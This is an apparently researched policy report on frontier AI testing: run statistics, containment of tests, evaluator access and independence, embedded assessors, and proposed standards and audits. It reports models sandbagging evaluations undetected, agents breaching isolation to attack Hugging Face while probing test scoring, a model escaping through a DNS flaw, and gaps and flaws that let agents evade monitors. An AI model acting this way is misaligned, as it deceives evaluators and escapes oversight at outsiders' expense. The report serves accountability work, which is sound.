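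A model that recognizes a test can lower its capability score by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when researchers told it to evade monitoring. Because the researchers had asked for this, the finding is evidence that Astra can sandbag, not that it tends to. It still gives evaluators another reason to interpret failures carefully, since a model can hide an ability it has but cannot fake a success such as obtaining the administrator's password hash.

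### How much ten runs can prove

Long cyber tests are expensive, so evaluators often run them only about ten times. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 95 percent interval for its true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent. At the lower end of that range, 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and at the upper end, 3 or fewer would be equally rare. The result is therefore reasonably consistent with both a model that rarely succeeds and one that usually does.

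If the model never succeeds in 10 runs, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate, *p*, is the value for which (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025, or about 31 percent. A model that could break into a network nearly one time in three might therefore appear unable to do it.

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
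| 12 of 12 | 74 to 100% |
| 0 of 100 | 0 to 4% |
| 30 of 100 | 21 to 40% |

These sample sizes are realistic. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's earlier 32-step range, The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs is not clearly more dangerous than one that succeeds in none. If the two were equally able and three of their 20 runs succeeded, all three successes would come from the same model about 21 percent of the time. Comparisons between sealed and open tests have the same problem. If sealing a test cut the success rate from 30 to 10 percent, evaluators would need about 60 runs under each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

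Staff time can be a bigger obstacle to repeated testing than the price of computing. GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $429 per successful run, so 100 runs would cost roughly $43,000. But its median run took 42.6 hours, so a person who had to watch all 100 runs in full would need about 4,300 hours, or around two and a half years of full-time work. Automated monitoring would greatly reduce this, but someone would still have to respond to alarms, and the tester might have to rebuild and recheck the environment between runs.

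Containment limits the number of runs by making each one more expensive to supervise and check, but it also allows evaluators to repeat a well-sealed test many more times without endangering anyone. On the open internet, every repetition gives the agent another chance to reach a real system. A sensible evaluator would therefore do most repetitions offline and reserve connected runs for questions it cannot answer offline. AISI has released a tool called optstop that helps reduce the cost by continuing an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough.

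Sealing a test can also make its statistics more trustworthy. All the intervals above assume that runs are independent, but AISI's runs in July were not, because agents could use what earlier agents had left online. In an offline test, testers can prevent this by resetting the environment between runs.

Making the runs fully independent would not remove the errors they all share. Every Zero Energy run used the same network, so the twelve successes are good evidence about that network, but it is only one example of a hardened company. The router fault was also present in every run. After a certain point, evaluators would learn more from building a second network than from attacking the first one another 50 times.

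### What each kind of test can support

The table assumes that the testers use adequate elicitation, enough runs and a model with its classifiers off.

| Claim | Sealed test | Allowlisted test | Open test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task | Strong support from a success, for the network and defences tested | Strong, if the transcripts rule out a copied answer | Strong, but copied answers are harder to rule out |
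| The model cannot do this task | Weak, because the agent may have lacked tools or information | Somewhat better, for attackers who need only the listed services | Best of the three, but still limited by small samples, low budgets and possible sandbagging |
| One model is more capable or more reckless than another | Strong with identical conditions and enough runs | Moderate, because live services change | Weak, because conditions change and runs can affect each other |
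| The model obeys stated limits | Good for the scenarios tested, if signs of a simulation do not change the result | Good for misuse of the listed services | Direct evidence, but at outsiders' risk |
| The model behaves well without stated limits | Moderate, with the same condition | Not an acceptable test | Not an acceptable test |
| The model would try to deceive people | Moderate for attempts, weak for whether they would succeed | Not an acceptable test on real people | Not an acceptable test on real people |
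| The model could defeat a real company's security team | Weak, unless the simulation includes skilled defenders | Weak, for the same reason | Weak, unless a consenting company provides the target and the defenders |

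## What containment does to evaluators' access and independence

Containment also affects who controls a test. An evaluator needs both access to the model and independence, meaning the freedom to choose its methods and report what it finds. Stricter security can increase access but reduce independence, because a developer may show its most sensitive systems only to evaluators who work in its building and on its terms.

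### How security requirements shift control

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked under such terms when they audited OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave them access to its internal code, documents and some technical staff. Both researchers had an escort and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. These precautions protect secrets but make it harder for evaluators to use their own tools, ask colleagues for a second opinion or recheck the data after they leave.

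The developer also decides which version of a model the evaluator can test, and when. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before release, but that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

Working on the developer's machines can also expose an evaluator's prompts and scoring methods. The EU Code's limit on storing them helps, but someone still has to watch a high-risk run as it happens. It would be better if the evaluator operated the monitor and the developer received only the alerts, unless an incident required more.

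Finally, security measures such as hardened sandboxes, live monitoring and on-call staff are a heavy expense for a university group. METR can probably afford them, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times CAISI's annual budget. If only a few organisations can meet the requirements, developers will have fewer evaluators to choose from, and the public will get fewer second opinions.

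### The developer's case for control

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators deeper access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes several risks. An evaluator could work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words, and with access to its internal calculations might recover some of its weights. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a careless evaluator could leak a method for getting past the safeguards.

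Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely, but evaluators are attractive targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public infrastructure. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. But evaluators also hold keys to more dangerous models. In June, for example, METR (2026) tested a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

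Companies also worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to the Straits Times report. This can happen without bad intent, because someone who reviews several companies will remember what worked at earlier ones.

The developer also has to answer for harm its model does from an evaluator's sandbox. After the incidents in Irregular's and AISI's environments, it would be unreasonable to expect developers to accept an evaluator's assurances about isolation without checking.

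These arguments support control over the network, the keys and the storage of sensitive data. They give much weaker support for letting the developer choose the question or approve the conclusions. A company can forbid anyone to take its weights off-site and still let the evaluator decide what to investigate.

### Three proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues separate access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they offer as an interpretation of the EU Code's vague wording on access.

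Access levels depend largely on how much of the model's internal workings an evaluator can see. With black-box access, the evaluator can send requests and read the replies, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal state and some ability to fine-tune the model. White-box access provides the full internal calculations and more freedom to change the model through training.

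| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: replies, written reasoning, versions from different points in training, helpful-only versions, classifiers that can be switched off | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, word probabilities and classifier responses | AL2 plus full internal calculations, custom training objectives and direct access to the classifiers |
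| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, tools, the company's statements about its own tests, and how its safeguards work and perform | AL1 plus detailed settings and the methods behind the company's tests | AL2 plus dataset contents, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
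| Errors it helps reduce | Mistaking a refusal for inability; missing obvious weaknesses | Missing abilities that fine-tuning would reveal; reading too much into a few samples | Missing hidden behaviour, backdoors or sandbagging |
| Suitable security | Access through an API; confidentiality agreement | The same, with separated duties and audit trails | Work on site, or through tools that keep the weights hidden |
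| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or cases where release depends on the result |

The paper discusses security in general and does not specify which measures apply at each level, so the table's security row is only a rough match.

Deeper access can make a test more accurate. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, but a tester who can see the model's word probabilities could calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. This method works less well when a dangerous answer could take many forms, or when the tester does not know what to look for.

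Deeper access mostly reduces false negatives, in which an evaluator misses a dangerous ability. More time and information can also reduce false positives, because evaluators can repeat tests that gave surprising results and check whether the test setup caused them.

In practice, access has often fallen short of even the lowest level. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues did not know of any company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 working days, or of any outside trial of white-box access to a closed model. They still thought companies could clearly provide AL2.

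The levels are useful terms for describing access, but they were designed around how much confidential information a developer shares rather than the risk to third parties. AL1 includes a helpful-only model with its classifiers off, which is all an evaluator needs to run a dangerous cyber test. AL3 adds information such as internal test reports, which poses little direct danger to anyone's network. A company that restricts internet access for safety could therefore give evaluators more information and time to make up for it.

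Charnock and colleagues note that richer information can partly make up for a short test, but that some flaws, such as backdoors, are very hard to find from outside the model, however much the evaluator knows about it. The levels also don't cover independence, so an evaluator could have everything in AL3 and still have no right to publish its findings.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" after Anthropic had pledged to admit embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. OpenAI also counts these pilots towards its commitments under the White House Accord.

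| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, through Goodfire's own software | The main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
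| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | It covers one run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, written reasoning, transcripts and safety documents | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Under Apollo's agreement, thezvi reports, six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on what training rewards and the other on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

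METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen run, but in October it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee doing the same work would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, will go ahead only if the two agree on its scope.

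Transluce has published unusually detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work on site for six weeks from early December. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and how any refusal affected its conclusions. It says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

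Critics agree that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious concern could easily decide to stay silent.

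OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. Some caution is reasonable in a first pilot, since much of a company's whole message history is unrelated to safety. But thezvi raises the more serious objection that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

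The assessors have considerable independence in judging the material they see but much less in choosing it. Transluce controls the text of its report, and Apollo can tell readers when a redaction weakens the evidence. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, therefore goes too far when its headline says the assessments do not look independent "at all".

### METR at Anthropic

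METR's embedded agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks and can be extended. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* reports that Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access but does not explain what that access included.

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, publishing its review of the part on misalignment on 20 October and the part on automated research on 5 November. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before. Its public list of posts does not link either new review to the embedded work. Until METR publishes findings from that work, it is hard to judge whether the broader access produced better evidence than OpenAI's narrower terms.

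The two companies had already given METR access for similar exercises. In March 2026, a METR employee reported several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

### What outside reviewers have found

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August, shows why access matters. The investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked rather than to steal the answers. They could hardly have learned that motive from the victim's logs alone.

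The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, so it could not show whether agents had behaved similarly in earlier weeks. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The volume of material also constrained the researchers. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so three people would each have had to read nearly 4,000 a day to finish in six days. The researchers therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that these agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. He also said that researchers lacked good methods for understanding what many agents were doing together. More days on site would have helped, but would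 not have made up for the lack of good methods.

The audit of OpenAI's monitoring, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, was narrower and more technical. The researchers examined how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or avoid the monitor. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

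They also estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The other 6 to 25 percent was outside the system.

A monitor can miss bad behaviour even in traffic that is eligible for monitoring. If it catches 90 percent of harmful actions in the traffic it covers, and harmful actions are spread evenly across all traffic, it would catch about 68 to 85 percent of the total. It would catch fewer if agents misbehaved more in the uncovered traffic, for example because they had learned where the monitor was absent.

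The estimate describes the system as it existed through 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. The public summary appeared on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the exercise ended. The delay gave OpenAI time to fix the flaws, but it also meant the public learned about the monitoring after many of the facts had changed.

### Payment, selection and secrecy

Evaluators can remain dependent on a company without taking its money. METR's *Featured Research* page states that the organization accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access and tokens that it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Transluce also takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. These arrangements are much better than a fee that depends on a satisfied client. But an evaluator that needs the same company's cooperation for its next project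 could still lose it by publishing a harsh report.

An evaluator that works for several developers depends less on each one, since losing one would not close it down. But developers then worry more about leaks to competitors. The evaluator can probably manage both problems by keeping its projects strictly separate internally, though this requires more staff.

It is harder to prevent companies from choosing their own evaluators while testing remains voluntary. OpenAI chose its four assessors and must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Screening people for security risks or conflicts of interest is sensible, but a company could also use it to exclude a known critic. It would help if the company had to explain any rejection to someone outside management.

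The company can also influence which questions get attention. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as confirming claims about critical capabilities and safeguards, or adding evidence about those claims. Checking claims is useful, but an evaluator limited to them may miss a risk the company has made no claims about.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. This is normal practice for security flaws, because publishing one early helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify for a finding about a model's behaviour, which attackers may be unable to exploit. In either case, the delay should have a time limit, or a company could release the model before the public learns of the problem.

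Confidentiality terms have varied even for METR's work with OpenAI:

- For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR could tell readers that no other redaction was important to its conclusions, except where the report said so.
- For its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.
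- After the monitoring audit, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

The March terms were the best for readers because readers could tell whether missing evidence mattered. The June terms are worrying because a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation. Neither case proves that OpenAI suppressed a finding, but under the monitoring audit's terms, readers would have no way to know whether it had. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent, and the terms for Apollo and Transluce are an improvement.

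Hiring creates another conflict of interest, because evaluators and developers recruit people with similar skills and an evaluator may be judging a future employer. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover conflict disclosures and "cool off" periods. A waiting period reduces the temptation to be lenient, though a long one could discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators.

The same concern can apply to whole organisations. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That counts in Goodfire's favour, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi reasonably compares it to contract work. That work may make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much independent assurance.

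Independence also depends on the employees who help evaluators from inside the company. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing a liaison to coordinate an outside evaluation. At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. The company later fired him and two other safety employees. Thezvi writes that the ostensible reason was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more reluctant to speak to evaluators. A written rule on what employees may share would protect both them and the company.

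### Testing without exposing either side's secrets

Some of these conflicts arise because one side has to trust the other with its secrets. CAISI has an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, on secure evaluations that would not expose those secrets.

One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that an enclave normally protects one user from a cloud provider, which can neither read the user's data nor secretly replace the program it promised to run. A double-blind evaluation needs the same protection between two users, the developer and the evaluator.

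A secure enclave can let an evaluator test a model without the developer revealing the model or the evaluator revealing the questions. Both sides first inspect and agree on the open-source program that the enclave will run. The developer then supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the questions, and the program releases only the agreed result, such as a score. In one trial, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used a private set of prompts to test whether a model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

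These tools could prevent a developer from training on an evaluator's questions and an evaluator from stealing a model. But they are not yet ready for every evaluation. Charnock and colleagues say the tools need to become more efficient for large computations, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

A fixed list of questions suits an enclave much better than a 30-hour cyber test, because people need to read the transcript of a long agentic test to detect cheating, investigate a strange result or stop an attack. The parties could agree in advance that a monitor inside the enclave would release records after an alarm, but they would have to rely on the monitor to detect incidents. An enclave also does not keep an agent off the internet unless its program and network rules block access.

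The technology also does not solve the contractual problems. A developer could take part in a fully private test and then refuse to let anyone publish the score.

### A checklist for independence

Transluce's published terms illustrate how to apply such a checklist, because they show that an evaluation can be strongly independent in some respects and only weakly in others.

| Question | Sign of independence | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
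|---|---|---|
| Who chose the people? | The evaluator did, and the developer can object only for stated reasons | OpenAI must approve them and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts |
| Who chose the subject? | The evaluator did, and it can follow unexpected leads | The pilot covers OpenAI's alignment tests; further access needs OpenAI's approval |
| Will readers learn about refusals? | The evaluator publishes its requests and the answers | Yes |
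| Who paid? | Nobody with an interest in the result | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Are the evaluator's methods protected? | It can use its own tools, and the developer cannot study or train on its tests | It can use some of its own tools; the announcement gives no limit on logging |
| Who controls the conclusions? | The evaluator does, and it can say when redactions matter | Transluce does, but it cannot publish results on internal-only models |
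| Who sees the full findings? | Someone outside management who can act on them | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Who settles disputes? | A body that neither side controls | OpenAI's executives and then the same committee |
| Can staff move between the two? | Only after a waiting period, with conflicts disclosed | OpenAI's protocols cover both |
| Does anyone check the repairs? | The evaluator tests them before the developer claims success | A broader assessment may follow in 2027, but its terms are not final |

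## Who should write and enforce a common standard

The terms a developer and an evaluator agree on apply only to their own tests. Another evaluator may accept weaker terms, and a developer that tests its models without an outside evaluator has nobody to negotiate with. A common standard would set a minimum for everyone. Someone would need to write it, check that testers follow it, and have the power to act when they don't. Different organisations could do these jobs.

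*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that people often call for "standards" without saying what they mean. The word can refer to best practice, which is advice; a formal standard, which is a document that a recognised body approves after the interested parties reach consensus; or a legal duty, which is a rule that a regulator or court can enforce. A rule can start as advice and later become a legal duty.

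Verified isolation is a good example to use for each route because the check is simple. Before each high-risk run, the tester tries to reach outside addresses from every machine and saves the result. If anything except an approved connection gets through, the run does not start.

### Practice agreed among developers and evaluators

In August, OpenAI promised to convene national institutes, evaluators and rival laboratories within weeks. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. The public results so far seem to be separate agreements with four evaluators and documents that OpenAI wrote itself, such as its September principles for assessors. In November, a company spokesperson was still promising to help "advance strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face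 Hack* (2026).

Companies can write rules quickly when they act alone. Anthropic published its practices for outside testers 39 days after it stopped its cyber evaluations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed on 28 September with early guidelines for safety cases. These are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called a full safety case an aspiration, but wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

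Companies also know their own systems best. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three layers of isolation: sandboxes that limit a model's actions, virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to get through these layers. This goes further than the simple check above, and a legislature probably could not have designed it within four months of the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI wrote this rule, applies it and judges the result itself.

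Evaluators have begun to write their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for embedded work have more than 100 signatories. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, has proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even if a company tries to deceive its auditors. Both efforts mainly address access and independence, so they could stop developers from dictating every term but would not ensure that test environments are sealed.

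The main objection to agreed practice is that developers can ignore it, so it constrains evaluators, the weaker party, more than developers. A developer can refuse to supply its model to an evaluator with poor isolation, but an evaluator that objects to a developer's practices can usually only withdraw and lose the work.

The voluntary approach has also been tried for a long time. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that the government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Many did, but two years later "containment" in those policies still mostly meant preventing the theft or escape of a model, and they included little about what an agent might do to strangers during a test.

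A defender of this route could reply that competitors push each other to improve. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators after Anthropic had done so, though no law required either company to act. But competition seems less effective at making companies keep such promises, since the access OpenAI then granted was narrower than its chief executive had promised.

### Guidance from national institutes

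On 22 September, the British prime minister committed the country to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI set out its part in a 12 October post on best practice for frontier developers. It said rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during a model's development. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) also describes the guidance as addressing gaps in both training and evaluation.

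The emphasis on development matters because a standard that applied only to outside tests would not have covered two of the year's incidents. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal evaluations, and the model that got through a misconfigured DNS server in September was in training.

AISI plans to work with developers and other partners, including CAISSI, to develop the technical practices it considers most urgent. The resulting best practice could later inform formal technical standards. The repairs AISI has made since July are a practical starting point.

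AISI says it does not want to mandate anything. This is partly necessity, since it has no regulatory power, but there is also a case for it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* argues that AISI should become an independent technical body that promotes international standards and supports outside assessments, but not a regulator. Developers give AISI unreleased models voluntarily, and would probably share less with an organisation that could fine them for what it found.

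The American centre has responded faster to incidents. The ten practices it wrote with the NSA and CISA appeared on 16 October, less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to ExecutiveGov, a NIST consortium task group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment gave feedback on the draft, and later phases may cover agent training and evaluation more fully. But the White House has already stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models, and could presumably also delay or weaken its guidance.

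An institute can also spread a practice by giving away the software for it. In June 2026, AISI released its Engineering Playbook, which includes open-source parts of its testing system. AISI says other organisations can adopt single components or use the whole design as a model for their platform. If such software ran the isolation check before every evaluation by default, a small university group would get the check without hiring a security team. But shared software also spreads its faults, and it cannot stop an operator from deliberately opening a connection, as AISI did a month after the release.

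Institutes have no direct power over a developer or evaluator that ignores them. Their supporters can reply that advice often gains force later. National Law Review expects the American practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and expects their definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. An evaluator that skipped the isolation check would then have to explain why it ignored published government advice.

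### The case for an international agreement

National guidance has limited reach because the developer, the evaluator and the victim may be in three different countries. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. A British or Australian rule would do little to restrict a test that an American company runs in the United States.

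Britain's position also shows how fragile access can be. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In September, AISI wrote that Anthropic had said nobody outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. By October, AISI was testing several of the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Britain's AI minister acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last.

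An international agreement could make this access more secure and let institutes accept each other's inspections, so an evaluator would not have to prove the same isolation to each government separately. It could also require an institute that learns of an intrusion to warn its counterpart in the victim's country.

The international network of institutes has been slow, taking 20 months from its founding to complete its first joint guidance, which does not cover agents. A few willing countries could go faster. AISI already works closely with the American centre, and in 2026 it announced a partnership with its Australian counterpart and published a joint statement on AI safety with Germany. An agreement between Britain and the US would cover most of the tests that have caused known harm, but it would leave out Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

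### Should an institute that had an accident write the rules?

AISI wants to help define good practice for a kind of test that went wrong when it ran one. The accident should not disqualify it, because the same rule would exclude OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular, leaving few people with experience of such dangerous tests. AISI also handled its incident comparatively well. It published an account a week after discovering the problem, and in October it described its repairs in the hope that other testers could use them. This experience should improve its advice.

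AISI's interest in realistic testing is a better reason for concern. A rule on internet access would restrict AISI's own work, so AISI may prefer one that leaves more to the tester's judgement. Its current rule for its own tests is already less strict than Anthropic's. CAISI has a similar conflict of interest because it both runs tests and writes guidance on them.

For much the same reason, the Federation of American Scientists objected to having the NSA both set and apply the threshold for dangerous models. It proposes instead that outside assessors examine the evidence and government agencies make the final decision, as happens under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. The federation accepts that this would take more time and money.

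The same separation would suit AISI, which could help write the rules while somebody else checked whether it followed them. Its British partner, the NCSC, is not the ideal judge of the repairs because it helped with them. Another country's institute or a qualified private evaluator would be more independent. AISI has already accepted the principle of outside review by asking METR to review its July incident.

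### Accreditation and pooled funding

Developers currently choose most of their outside evaluators, which gives those evaluators a reason not to annoy the developers. Before the incidents, *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, reported concerns that companies could capture the auditors they hire.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes putting a federal body between the two sides. It would work roughly as follows:

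1. The clearinghouse sets minimum standards and accredits auditing firms that meet them.
2. Developers that choose to take part pay fees, which finance the system and help new firms enter the market.
3. The clearinghouse, not the developer, assigns an accredited firm to each audit.
4. The firm carries out the audit, and the government oversees the firm through the clearinghouse.

The federation's scheme resembles American financial auditing, in which an independent board overseen by the government accredits the firms that audit public companies. It goes further by denying AI companies the choice of auditor that public companies still have.

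Suppose that five accredited firms would find a dangerous flaw with probabilities of 30, 50, 60, 70 and 90 percent. A developer that wanted an easy audit, and knew which firm was weakest, could hire that firm and reduce the chance of discovery to 30 percent. Random assignment would raise the chance to 60 percent. An assigner that knew the firms' abilities could do better by matching firms to audits, since a firm that is good at examining training data may be poor at running a cyber range.

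A federal body might not be fully independent either. The federation argues that two recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It sees private auditors under public oversight as a way to preserve some neutral expertise. But the clearinghouse would be part of the federal government, so an administration hostile to testing could presumably pressure it too. Fixed terms for its leaders and published reasons for each assignment might help.

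The scheme's larger weakness is that developers can stay out. A company that expected a harsh audit could keep choosing its own evaluator, so the clearinghouse might audit mainly the developers that needed it least. The government could reduce this problem by buying AI only from participating companies. That would strongly encourage some developers to join but have little effect on one that did not want government contracts.

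Accreditation would also have to cover containment. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests requiring a record in red-teaming, strong internal security and approved methods that can change with the technology. These criteria are sensible, but Irregular had tested models for several leading developers and would probably have met the first before July, yet its test environment still had an open connection. An accrediting body should therefore inspect the test environments themselves, for example by planting a hidden internet connection and seeing whether the evaluator's checks find it.

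Competitors that pool money for a joint scheme may also face antitrust concerns. The Tech Policy Press proposal would address this by having an independent organisation manage the fund, as the nonprofit Meridian Institute initially did for the AI Safety Fund. This would also make it harder for the largest contributors to influence which evaluators receive money.

Accreditation already exists for less dangerous testing. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* describes a scheme in Singapore for companies that test generative AI applications. The scheme assesses their technical ability and introduces accredited firms to potential customers. An institute could adapt the assessment, but a firm that can test a bank's chatbot may not know how to contain an agent that is trying to break into a network.

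### Legal duties

Only the law can bind a developer that refuses every voluntary scheme. Existing laws and the main bills in Congress concentrate on documents, assessments and incident reports. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes two of these bills. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to explain how they review risks before using a model internally, send confidential risk summaries to the Commerce Department, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would extend reporting to some models that companies use only internally.

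Neither bill, as described, would require a tester to check its isolation. Requiring developers to report every intrusion could still help indirectly, because a regulator might notice that several involved the same supplier long before the companies shared information with each other.

Fist and colleagues want to avoid a new regulatory system that somebody could misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. Isolation rules could have this effect if they were so expensive that only the largest developers could afford to run tests. A rule that requires a result, such as no unapproved connection, is less likely to do this than one that requires particular equipment.

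A binding federal law is also unlikely to pass. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the November elections gave Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. An AI bill would need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, which he thinks is possible. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united Democratic party would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives. He sees signs of broad support for mandatory incident reporting to Congress, and notes that lawmakers can attach measures to must-pass bills.

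### California's suit against OpenAI

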